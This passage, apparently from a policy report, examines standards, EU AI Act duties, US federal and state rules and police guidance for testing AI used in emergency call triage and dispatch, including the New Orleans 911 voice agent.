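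The draft standard on bias sensibly covers both data and design choices, since either can cause unequal errors, but its definition of bias may be too narrow. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". On a strict reading, that would exclude the bias Obermeyer and colleagues studied in American health software, because the software predicted costs, as its specification required. It would also exclude longer waits at the edge of a county that result from a service specifying the lowest average response time.

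The companion draft on datasets may help assessors catch some of these problems. According to ETUC, the draft defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. An assessor who checked relevance carefully might question using costs to represent illness.

Until the bias standard is finished, auditors can use ISO/IEC TS 12791, which describes ways to treat unwanted bias in models that classify cases or estimate numbers. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, points out that TS 12791 is a technical specification and does not have the status of a standard.

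Emergency services may find it hard to influence the EU's AI standards. Unfinished projects are confidential, so outsiders usually have to wait for a public enquiry. Germany's enquiry on the risk management draft ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) offers the draft from €173.40. On 27 November Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies write these standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Ambulance and fire services have good reason to support her request, because drafting committees decide technical details that can affect which callers a system fails.

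### Standards borrowed from medicine

Medical researchers have gone further than most in agreeing what a study of AI should report. Three of their guidelines match stages of evidence that an emergency service needs:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a predictive model. Researchers have to describe where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, how many cases they used and how well the model was calibrated.
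- DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early studies of AI in live use. It covers how staff used the software, what training they had, and any errors or safety problems.
- CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials. Researchers have to give the software's version, say how they handled poor or missing input data, and explain how people used the output.

These checklists would have helped with several of the studies described earlier. Researchers reporting on Epic's first sepsis model under TRIPOD+AI would have had to state that billing codes defined the disease, which would have warned hospitals about the accuracy figure. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers in a trial like Copenhagen's should report what happens to calls the software cannot process, which made up a quarter of the calls in that trial.

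These checklists apply to research reports, so nobody certifies software against them. A complete report gives a chief the information needed to judge a study, but the study may have found that the tool has no effect. The Copenhagen trial is useful partly because its researchers reported a disappointing result in such detail.

BS 30440, which Britain's national standards body published in 2023, is closer to a product test. It specifies how to validate healthcare AI, from the first idea through development and validation to deployment and monitoring, and an assessor can audit a product against it. A successful audit would show a chief that the provider had evidence for each stage, including evidence that the product works in its intended setting, but not that it works in a city where the provider never tested it, or that it meets a universal level of accuracy, since the standard does not set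 one.

The specification suits a tool that recognises cardiac arrest much better than one that ranks buildings for fire inspection or sends police patrols. England's NHS clinical safety standards have the same limitation. A fire chief can use the method from either, but could not expect a supplier of fire software to hold a certificate.

### The emergency sector's own standards

Emergency services already use numerical standards for their human staff. NENA, the US association for 911 professionals, has a standard that centres should answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. APCO, an association of public safety communications staff, wrote a quality assurance standard with NENA that contains the 2% norm for reviewing calls. For career fire departments, the National Fire Protection Association's standard 1710 has long set a travel time of four minutes for the first engine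 in 90% of cases. These figures bind a service only if a law, contract or the service's own rules adopt them.

The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintain the script behind the OMEGA-to-ECHO levels, accredit centres whose call-takers follow the Academies' scripts closely enough in a sample of reviewed calls. This accreditation is demanding, but it assesses whether people ask the right questions. If a centre adds software that suggests a priority from the caller's voice, its accreditation is no evidence that the suggestions are right.

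As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that NENA, APCO, the Academies or the two main European groups had issued a binding test for AI. One of the European groups, the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), published *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024) to explain the new law to emergency call centres. The paper lists duties such as managing risk, using representative data and keeping a person in control, but does not propose a test. It calls these duties "relatively light", although it warns that regular testing, monitoring and documentation may take significant work.

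British APCO, a separate association in the United Kingdom, based its white paper *Artificial Intelligence in Public Safety* (2024) on a round table it held in September 2024. The paper lists questions to help control rooms decide whether they are ready for AI, such as whether they have suitable data and can support the software. One of its best suggestions is to ask whether simple automation would work as well. It also recommends monitoring for drift and keeping a fallback. The paper's evidence is weaker than its advice. It says that Humberside Police successfully used AI to transcribe calls and assist call handlers, but gives no error rate.

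The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, wrote in *Six Steps Policymakers Can Take Now for Safer and More Effective AI* (2024) that "there are no standardized testing protocols and evaluation methods" for AI in general, much less for public safety. OpenSAT was a partial exception, but nobody had a standard way to test a whole triage or dispatch product.

The first half of that claim is becoming outdated. Since 2024, standards bodies have published ISO/IEC 42005, ISO/IEC 42006 and EN 18286, and they are drafting documents on testing, accuracy and bias. Almost all of this work applies to every industry. The claim still seems to hold for public safety, because no sector body has turned the general methods into a shared set of test calls with agreed answers and scoring rules.

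The Policing Project expected formal standards to take years and suggested that states fund universities to write test methods in the meantime. The University of Washington's evaluation of Seattle's AI could supply one such method if the researchers publish how they ran the test as well as their results. Other cities could then repeat it, which would be more useful than separate studies that each define undertriage differently.

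### Which checks the standards cover

The next table lists the checks an audit needs and the documents relevant to each. The last column covers only published documents, because committees could still add numbers to their drafts.

| Check | Published | Being drafted | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and target are right | ISO/IEC 42005, BS 30440 (health only) | prEN 18228 | None |
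| The data are sound | ISO/IEC 5259 series | prEN 18284 | None |
| Accuracy on local calls | TRIPOD+AI, BS 30440 (health only) | prEN 18229-4, ISO/IEC 42119 series, ISO/IEC 26582 | None |
| Accuracy of transcripts | None specific | ISO/IEC 23282 | None |
| Effect on decisions and outcomes | DECIDE-AI, CONSORT-AI | None found | None |
| Error rates by group | ISO/IEC TS 12791 | prEN 18283 | None |
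| Waiting times by district | NFPA 1710 (fire) | None found | 4 minutes' travel in 90% of cases, with or without AI |
| Failures, attacks and fallbacks | NHS clinical safety standards (health only) | prEN 18282 | None |
| Updates and drift | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 | prEN 18228 | None |
| Logs and incident reports | None specific | prEN 18229-1, ISO/IEC 24970, ISO/IEC 25870 | None |
| Review of sampled calls | APCO and NENA's quality assurance standard | None found | 2% of calls, for human call-takers |

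None of the published documents sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum rate of undertriage for AI. The only numbers in the table come from standards for the service as a whole, which a centre could meet while using dangerous software. For example, the first engine could arrive within four minutes at 90% of fires while the software kept sending ambulances to the wrong patients.

Standards bodies have good reasons to avoid a single performance threshold. Positive predictive value varies with how common the emergency is, so the same model could meet a fixed minimum in one city and fall below it in another. The right balance of misses and false alarms also depends on how many crews a service has.

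Neither reason applies as strongly to a minimum sensitivity for a well-defined emergency. A confirmed cardiac arrest is much the same event everywhere, and a sector body could require software to detect at least as many cardiac arrests as trained call-takers do. A limit on undertriage across all calls would be harder to set, because experts would first have to agree on the right priority for each call. The dispute over Quebec's figures shows how widely experts can disagree, so a shared definition of undertriage would probably have to come first.

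In the meantime, a service has to set its own pass mark, but it can borrow methods from these standards. A contract for a cardiac arrest model might require a test on at least 300 arrests from local calls, reported according to TRIPOD+AI. It might also require the model to find more arrests than call-takers do without it, and to raise no more than 20 false alarms for each extra arrest found. If the model found 255 of the 300, its sensitivity would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 89%. That would be clearly better than the 72.8% that call-takers achieved in the English study, though a fairer comparison would use the centre's own call-takers on the same 300 calls.

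## What does European Union law require before deployment?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, meaning those that could seriously harm people, and gives duties to both the provider and the deployer. Most software that classifies emergency calls or helps with dispatch is on the list. Neither EU law nor the standards set a pass mark for emergency AI. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but a late amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European ambulance service can switch on a new triage tool without meeting them.

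### Which emergency systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 5(d) covers AI systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to prioritize those dispatches, or to triage emergency patients. A high-risk system is legal as long as its provider and deployer meet their duties.

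The boundary is clearest in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission repeats the emergency examples on its website's *Essential Services* page. The draft came out in May, more than three months after the legal deadline, and consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but there was no public sign of it by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

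Under the draft, classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. These are some of its examples:

| Software | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Listens to a live call and helps the call-taker judge how serious it is | High-risk |
| Screens queued calls and alerts a call-taker to life-threatening ones | High-risk |
| Judges urgency in chats with a mental health crisis service | High-risk |
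| Transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) |
| Forecasts floods or wildfires, with no link to dispatch | Outside point 5(d) |
| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | On the list, but exempt |

The first example closely resembles Corti's software. The tool transcribes the call, compares it with data from past calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. The European Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list. Seattle's main defence of its prompts, that the dispatcher makes the final decision, would therefore not take them off the list.

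The line between transcription and classification is harder to draw. A tool that picks out "not breathing" for the call-taker is outside point 5(d) because, according to the draft, it does not evaluate the call, while a tool that uses keywords to rank police calls is high-risk. But a misheard symptom can mislead the call-taker as badly as a wrong classification, and the Act's accuracy requirements will not apply to the first tool. The draft is stricter about speech-to-text software for benefit interviews, which it classifies as high-risk in principle but exempts, partly because the case handler is present and can check the summary.

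Transcription can still become part of a high-risk system. The draft treats several AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a speech recogniser that feeds a triage model must meet the requirements along with the model. An auditor should therefore check which systems use the transcript.

It is less certain whether point 5(d) covers other uses in emergency services. It probably covers gunshot detection if the purpose is to decide where to send police, since the draft includes systems that decide this without a call. Software that ranks buildings for fire inspection seems to fall outside it, because an inspection is not an emergency response. A model like New York's, which helped choose fire companies to close, might also fall outside it, although closing a company can affect every later call in a district.

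### The wildfire exemption

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but pose no significant risk of harm. A system can qualify if it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

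The European Commission illustrates this exemption with two wildfire examples. In the high-risk example, software predicts how a fire will develop and either triggers a dispatch automatically or gives a "clear recommendation of staff allocation". In the exempt example, software interprets weather data before a probable emergency and provides "preparatory intelligence" for placing firefighters in advance. Analysts and a commander then evaluate and confirm the priorities.

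The form of the output seems to separate the two examples. The law firm Cuatrecasas interprets the draft to mean that a system cannot be preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. Timing does not separate the examples, because the high-risk one also includes placing resources in advance. Human control does not either, because staff make the decisions in both and, under the draft, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by adding human review.

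Suppose a commander has ten crews to place in three forest districts. One version of a tool estimates the chance of a serious fire tomorrow at 30%, 12% and 3%. Another uses the same estimates to recommend sending seven crews to the first district, three to the second and none to the third. The second version is clearly high-risk. The first looks like the exempt example, although a percentage could also count as an evaluation. If the model badly underestimates the danger in the third district, a commander who trusts either version may leave that district without a crew.

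The line clearly separates a plain weather map from automatic dispatch, but it is unclear where risk scores, which lie between the two, fall. A provider could move a product across the line by replacing a recommendation with a coloured map, even if commanders still placed their crews in the same way.

A better test would measure how much the output changes decisions. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers chose the software's preferred patient much more often when they could see its choice. A fire service could run a similar comparison in a planning exercise by showing the scores to commanders on randomly chosen days. But the provider has to classify the product before selling it, and may not have this evidence by then.

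The provider of an exempt system must still write down its reasoning for the exemption before the product goes on sale, give it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. A service that buys an exempt tool should ask for the same document. If the service will rely largely on the tool's scores to decide where crews go, it would be wise to test the tool as if it were high-risk.

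### What the provider has to do

For a high-risk system, the main requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act:

1. **Risk management.** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. **Data.** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the place and setting where the system will be used, and the provider must check them for bias. If the system was not trained on data, these rules apply only to its test data.
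3. **Documentation.** A technical file must give authorities enough information to check compliance. Small companies can use a simplified form.
4. **Logs.** The system must record events automatically. Providers and deployers have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short. The fault behind London's 2017 outage took 18 months to appear.
5. **Human oversight.** The design must let people understand the system's limits, notice when it fails, guard against automation bias and override it.
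6. **Accuracy and security.** The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider states in the instructions. It must also withstand faults and attacks, including tampering with its training data. If it keeps learning after deployment, the provider must limit feedback loops.

These duties cover many of the checks an audit needs, but they leave gaps. The data rules could reveal that a model was trained on another country's calls, but no article requires testing it on each buyer's own calls. The oversight rules concern whether people can override the software, and a system could meet them without improving anyone's decisions. In Copenhagen, for example, dispatchers could override the alerts, but the alerts made no clear difference.

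An emergency service can also become a provider unintentionally, for example by instructing a general-purpose chatbot to rank incoming calls. This gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so the service takes on the provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, normally requires the original provider to share technical information. The requirement does not apply if the original provider has clearly said that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, in which case the service would have to document a model without being able to see how it works.

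The amendment may make testing for bias easier by extending to deployers a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The service may use this data only if it is strictly necessary and other data would be inadequate, and must delete it afterwards. But nobody else may have access to the data, so an independent team that links calls to hospital records would find it hard to use this provision and would probably need another legal basis.

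The Act also allows tests in real conditions before a product goes on sale. These tests can last six months, extendable once by up to six more, and generally require participants' informed consent. A caller whose husband has collapsed cannot give meaningful consent to an experiment. The Copenhagen trial ran for more than a year, which would exceed the time limit. Shadow mode should be easier to arrange because nobody acts on the output, but privacy law still applies.

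### Self-assessment under Annex VI

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. For systems under point 5(d), this is normally a first-party audit. Article 43(2), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to follow a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

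Annex VI sets out three checks, according to SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

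The company then signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the product. A CE mark on dispatch software does not mean that anyone outside the company has tested the software.

For some biometric systems, such as face recognition, a notified body has to examine the quality management system and the documentation if no harmonised standard covers the requirements or the provider has not fully applied one. By contrast, providers of emergency triage software can assess themselves even though most of the relevant standards do not exist yet. The amended Act's list of specialisms for notified bodies has a category for biometrics but none for emergency calls.

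### The medical device route

Some triage tools will get an outside check because they are also medical devices. EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. When a product falls under both that law and Annex III of the AI Act, the provider must follow the medical device procedure, which then also covers the Act's requirements. Notified bodies for medical devices that meet certain conditions can make these assessments for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

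The assessment route depends heavily on what the provider says the product is for. Software that the provider says can recognise cardiac arrest may well be a medical device. In several of the Commission's examples for point 5(d), the software ranks or directs patients "without performing clinical assessment", which leaves it on the self-assessment route. A provider therefore has a reason to describe its product as an administrative aid. An auditor should compare that description with the product's advertising and with how dispatchers use it.

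Police and fire dispatch tools will rarely qualify as medical devices, so their providers will usually assess the tools themselves. A tool that identifies strokes could therefore face an outside check while one that sends armed police does not, even though both can put lives at risk.

### What the emergency service has to do

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, although separate rules apply to law enforcement. Callers in Seattle received no such notice. The European law does not specify how to inform somebody in the middle of an emergency, but a service could put a general notice on its website and add a short message after the call.

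Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The deployer describes:

- how, when and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system could affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee it
- what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

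The deployer then sends the results of the assessment to the national authority. The assessment would have required a city like Seattle to consider who might suffer if a prompt wrongly diverted a call. But it mostly records what the deployer expects to happen, and the deployer can base parts of it on the provider's earlier work. Article 27 does not require a measured undertriage rate.

The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment where it already covers the required points, and calls for the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire. These changes should save work, but services may treat a privacy assessment as a safety assessment, even though a tool can protect every recording and still miss strokes in people with certain accents.

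Providers must register high-risk systems in the EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them, with a summary of the rights assessment. Entries for point 5(d) should be public, so a journalist could find out that an ambulance service uses AI on emergency calls, a discovery that took two and a half years in Seattle.

### Police assessments of individuals

The Act has further rules for police software that assesses people. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A system can still be legal if it supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

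Point 6 of Annex III makes several other police uses high-risk. They include estimating a person's risk of becoming a victim, estimating a person's risk of offending when the estimate is not based solely on profiling, judging the reliability of evidence, profiling people during investigations, and lie detection. Providers of these systems also assess their own systems' compliance, and the database entries for these police uses are not public.

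Software that forecasts where crime will happen, such as PredPol's, fits poorly into these categories because point 6 deals with individuals rather than places. Such software might fall under point 5(d) if its purpose were to decide where police respond to emergencies, but planning routine patrols fits that point less well. The Act may therefore impose few requirements on one of the kinds of system most exposed to feedback loops.

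### When the duties start

Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council set these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems on the Annex III list, including point 5(d) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
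| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A triage tool that is both a medical device and listed in Annex III seems to fit the first two rows, and the amendment is unclear about which date applies. The answer could also affect the rights assessment, because Article 27 applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III.

Article 111 exempts systems from the Act if they are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private ambulance company could therefore keep using an older product indefinitely if the product was not intended for public authorities and its design stayed the same.

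The protection covers every identical copy of a product. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a dispatch tool in November 2027, it can sell identical copies in 2029 without a conformity assessment. A public ambulance service that buys a copy in 2029 may have little more than a year to make it comply. The purchase contract should state that deadline and who will pay for the work.

This rule could also discourage improvements. Suppose a provider learns that its model misses too many strokes in older women. If fixing this requires a significant design change, the provider must make the whole system comply with the Act immediately, whereas it could wait if it left the system unchanged. It is unclear whether retraining the same model on better data would count as such a change.

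### The arguments over self-assessment and delay

The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, which they say would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date. Without the delay, small suppliers might have paid for one set of tests in 2026 and another when the standards arrived.

This is a reasonable argument for delaying some of the paperwork, but a weaker one for delaying accuracy tests. Harmonised standards are a voluntary way to show compliance, and researchers already know how to test a cardiac arrest model on local calls. A centre with 100,000 calls a year will take about 133,000 during the 16-month postponement, and about 1,300 of those would be cardiac arrests at the rate used earlier. Systems that reach the market in those months also gain the protection of Article 111.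 The delay matters less for software that public services already had, because its 2030 deadline was in the original Act.

According to the leasing trade body Leaseurope, an earlier version of the amendment would have started the duties once standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The fixed date gives providers more certainty, but it also means the duties could start before the accuracy standard is ready, which would revive the argument for another delay.

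The EU's stated reason for self-assessment is that outside certifiers, called notified bodies, had little experience of these systems, so the law should limit their role at first. Providers also know their own software best, and can assess an update without waiting for a notified body. The cost of an outside assessment might drive a small supplier out of the market.

The main argument against letting providers assess their own systems is that a provider chooses the target, the test data and the acceptable level of risk, and profits if the product passes. Even an honest assessment can be wrong. Epic's calculations for its first sepsis model were correct, but they used a flawed definition of sepsis.

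Adding a notified body might not fix this, because a body that only read the same documents could accept the same flawed definition. An outside assessment would be worth much more if the assessor had to run the software on calls the provider had never seen. The Act does not require this for point 5(d), but an emergency service can make it a condition of purchase now.

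## What do the United States and the United Kingdom require before deployment?

The EU's AI Act names emergency dispatch, but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a comparable law. The US government has written detailed safeguards for its own AI, but they do not apply to the cities and counties that answer most 911 calls. British police have professional guidance on testing, and a general duty under equality law gives it some legal force.

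### The federal memorandum

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which is usually known by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum mainly tells agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety.

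When AI plays that part in a decision, agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including:

- safety-critical functions of emergency services
- diagnosing patients or assessing their risk
- forecasting crime, or detecting weapons and violent activity, for law enforcement
- translation that directly informs an agency's decision or action.

The last item could cover live translation of an emergency call, whereas the European draft guidelines exclude plain transcription tools from their category for emergency calls.

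Before a high-impact system goes live, the agency has to take four steps:

1. **Test it.** The tests must reflect the outcomes the agency expects in the real world. If the supplier keeps its model secret, the agency can send it queries and study the answers, or give the supplier test cases and collect the results.
2. **Assess its impact.** The agency compares the expected benefit with its existing process, judges whether the data suit the purpose, and describes possible harm to privacy and civil rights.
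3. **Get a second opinion.** Somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment.
4. **Accept the risk.** A named official signs for it.

After launch, the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators, and offer people a human review and an appeal where appropriate. It must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements.

The first step is sensible because it works even when a supplier keeps its model secret. For example, a federal rescue service could play 500 recorded calls to the supplier's software and count the misses without seeing any code. But the memorandum sets no pass mark, and the reviewer works for the agency that wants the system. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system could not sue an agency for violating it.

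Agencies can lawfully bypass the safeguards through waivers or pilots. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the officer approves them. People must also be able to opt in or out where possible, though emergency callers could rarely do so.

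### What agencies have reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or switch off the systems that lacked them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to list their AI uses every year and report any waivers. Government Executive (2026) reported 445 high-impact uses in April. According to FedScoop, most federal AI uses were still in pilots or earlier phases, so the pilot exemption could matter a lot.

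The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguards for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired or pulled back four others, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when the article appeared.

Waivers were very rare. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies to use one, for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact anyway. Several agencies instead relabelled systems as not high-impact, including the Department of Energy for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot and the Environmental Protection Agency for records management software. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is very different from a system that dispatches ambulances. But relabelling is easier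 than getting a waiver, because it removes every safeguard at once and does not need renewing each year.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025. The entry closest to emergency work was a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. The earlier inventory listed it as a pilot, although the Coast Guard had used it operationally since September 2024 and had retired it by July.

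The term "principal basis" is open to interpretation. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that software for evaluating job applicants would usually not be high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the software's work, the decision is based on that review. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without being subject to the safeguards.

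The objection is stronger for dispatch than for hiring, because a recruiter can reread an application, while a dispatcher has only seconds and cannot check how software weighed a caller's tone of voice. So even by the hiring office's reasoning, a prompt like Seattle's should often count as a principal basis. An agency could still conclude otherwise on the grounds that the dispatcher makes the decision.

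The memorandum was still in use at the end of September 2026. The Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses in its inventory, and FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general told it to classify such uses better.

### What reaches a local 911 center

M-25-21 covers AI that federal agencies use or that others use on their behalf. It does not cover AI used by a county's call centre, even if federal money helped to pay for the centre. It also does not apply to Washington's city government.

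Federal medical device law can apply to a tool used locally, because the Food and Drug Administration regulates some software meant to help diagnose or treat patients. As in Europe, whether the law covers a product depends largely on what the provider says it is for.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a state or federal statute that sets tests for AI on 911 calls. Some broader state laws come close, and Texas has gone furthest. *S.B. No. 1964* took effect in September 2025 and binds both state agencies and local governments. It applies to AI intended to make, or be a "controlling factor" in, a decision that significantly affects a person's access to a government service. Sending an ambulance is surely such a service. A controlling factor includes anything "capable of altering the outcome", which is broader than the federal test and could easily cover a prompt that diverts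 callers to a nurse.

For such systems, the law requires a state department to write minimum standards that local governments must adopt. The standards must require a record of the system's performance measures and security risks before launch, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its purpose. Local governments must also review the systems they use and post a standard notice on their websites.

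The law does not explicitly require anyone to measure performance on local calls, and much depends on the department's rules. Its exceptions closely resemble the EU's, including one for preparatory tasks, so a risk map might be exempt here too. Only state agencies and their vendors must carry out impact assessments, and those assessments are confidential.

Other state laws help less:

- **Colorado** repealed its broad AI law in May 2026. The replacement deals with transparency and consumers' rights, and starts on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).
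- **California** requires police officers to disclose when they use AI to write a report, as KVPR (2025), a public radio station, reported. This can help a defence lawyer months later, but does nothing for the person calling 911.
- **California** also requires automated callers to say when a recorded message uses an AI-generated voice, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. The rule covers machines that call people, and an emergency voice agent does the reverse.

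GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes an executive order intended to limit states' power to regulate AI. The order's plan for federal legislation makes an exception for state rules on the AI that state governments buy and use themselves, so it threatens rules for private companies more than rules for public emergency services.

Some cities have surveillance ordinances, which usually require a public report and a council vote before a department buys technology that watches people. These ordinances are good at making purchases public, but they focus mainly on privacy and civil rights, and few councils would consider a dispatch prompt surveillance. Seattle never assessed its prompts under its ordinance. No American city appears to require a bias audit of software that helps decide who gets an ambulance, though New York City requires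 one for hiring software.

Conditions on federal grants could fill part of the gap, because many police and emergency services depend on the money. Civil rights law already bars grant recipients from discriminating by race, colour or national origin, but it does not require them to test software before using it. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed the part of its regulations that covered unintentional discrimination. Discrimination by a speech recogniser that misunderstands Vietnamese accents would almost always be unintentional.

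A city can still set its own requirements in the contract without waiting for anyone else to act. It could copy M-25-21's advice to test in real conditions, check that the supplier did not train its model on the test cases, and forbid the supplier to train commercial products on the agency's data without permission. GovCIO Media & Research reports that newer federal guidance requires AI vendors to supply user guides and a way for users to send feedback. A small county may lack the bargaining power to demand all this, but a state that negotiates one contract for all its centres could include a shared test.

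### The New Orleans voice agent

On 6 August 2026 the Shreveport Times, a Louisiana newspaper, wrongly reported that New Orleans would answer 911 calls with AI instead of a human. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran versions of the incorrect story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The Shreveport Times later apologised, according to *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026) by the Orleans Parish Communication District, the city's 911 agency.

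The agency rebutted the story but confirmed that AI answers some calls. Orleans Parish Communication District's *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* says this happens only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported. The AI then asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. If so, it tells the caller that help is under way, and if not, it connects the caller to a human.

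Karl Fasold, who runs the agency, told the radio company Audacy that each crash brings in 20 or more calls, and a caller with a heart attack could wait behind all of them. In Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a reprint of a local newspaper's report, Fasold estimated that the tool saves at least two hours of call-taking time a day at a centre about 40% short of full staffing.

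But nobody explicitly tells callers that they are talking to AI, although Government Technology describes the voice as obviously not human. Fasold and two computer scientists at Tulane University knew of no city policy on this. The agency did not plan to announce when a similar agent would start answering its non-emergency line. A Texas city would probably have to tell callers, because a second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires government bodies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, even if it is obvious.

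A short announcement that the voice is software would add a second or two to each call. It could matter most to a caller who answers yes to the agent's question but has something new to report, such as that a passenger has stopped breathing since the first call. If the agent only reassures people who say yes, this news may never reach a dispatcher. A caller who knows that the voice is software may be quicker to insist on a person. Fasold's public accounts include the time saved but not the number of calls in which someone had new information.

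After a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025, the agent answered the first two 911 calls and passed them to a human, according to Fasold. For about 20 seconds, the incident was treated as a hit-and-run crash, though a human might have made the same first guess. But if these were the first calls about the attack, nobody had yet reported it, so the 200-metre rule should not have sent them to the agent. Perhaps there was another crash nearby, or the rule worked differently at the time. The start date is also unclear, since the agency says it has used the tool for two years and Government Technology says since 2023.

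Public documents could settle most of this, but no rule seems to have required the agency to publish any. Publishing them would also have helped the agency, because a reporter or resident could have checked the false story against them.

### The College of Policing's guidance

The College of Policing issues professional guidance to police forces in England and Wales. In *Validation and verification* (2025), published in June, it tells forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing the tool has already had, so a force in rural Wales could not rely on results from London.

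The page swaps the usual meanings of its two title words, to some extent. It uses "validation" for checks that a tool is safe, legal and fair, and "verification" for laboratory tests on data the tool has not seen. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The force assesses the risks, including the effects on equality and on data protection, and completes an algorithmic transparency report.
2. It audits the tool for bias by comparing results for different groups. The College gives the example of a model trained on domestic abuse cases, which may work badly for male victims or female perpetrators.
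3. It tests the tool on unseen data and judges the errors by the harm they would do. Missing a person in danger is far worse than sending burglary leaflets to one postcode too many.
4. It locks the tool and lets a few staff try it on live data, without letting the output affect the public. This closely resembles shadow mode.
5. The force's ethics body examines the results. The head of information security and the chief constable must both sign off before deployment.

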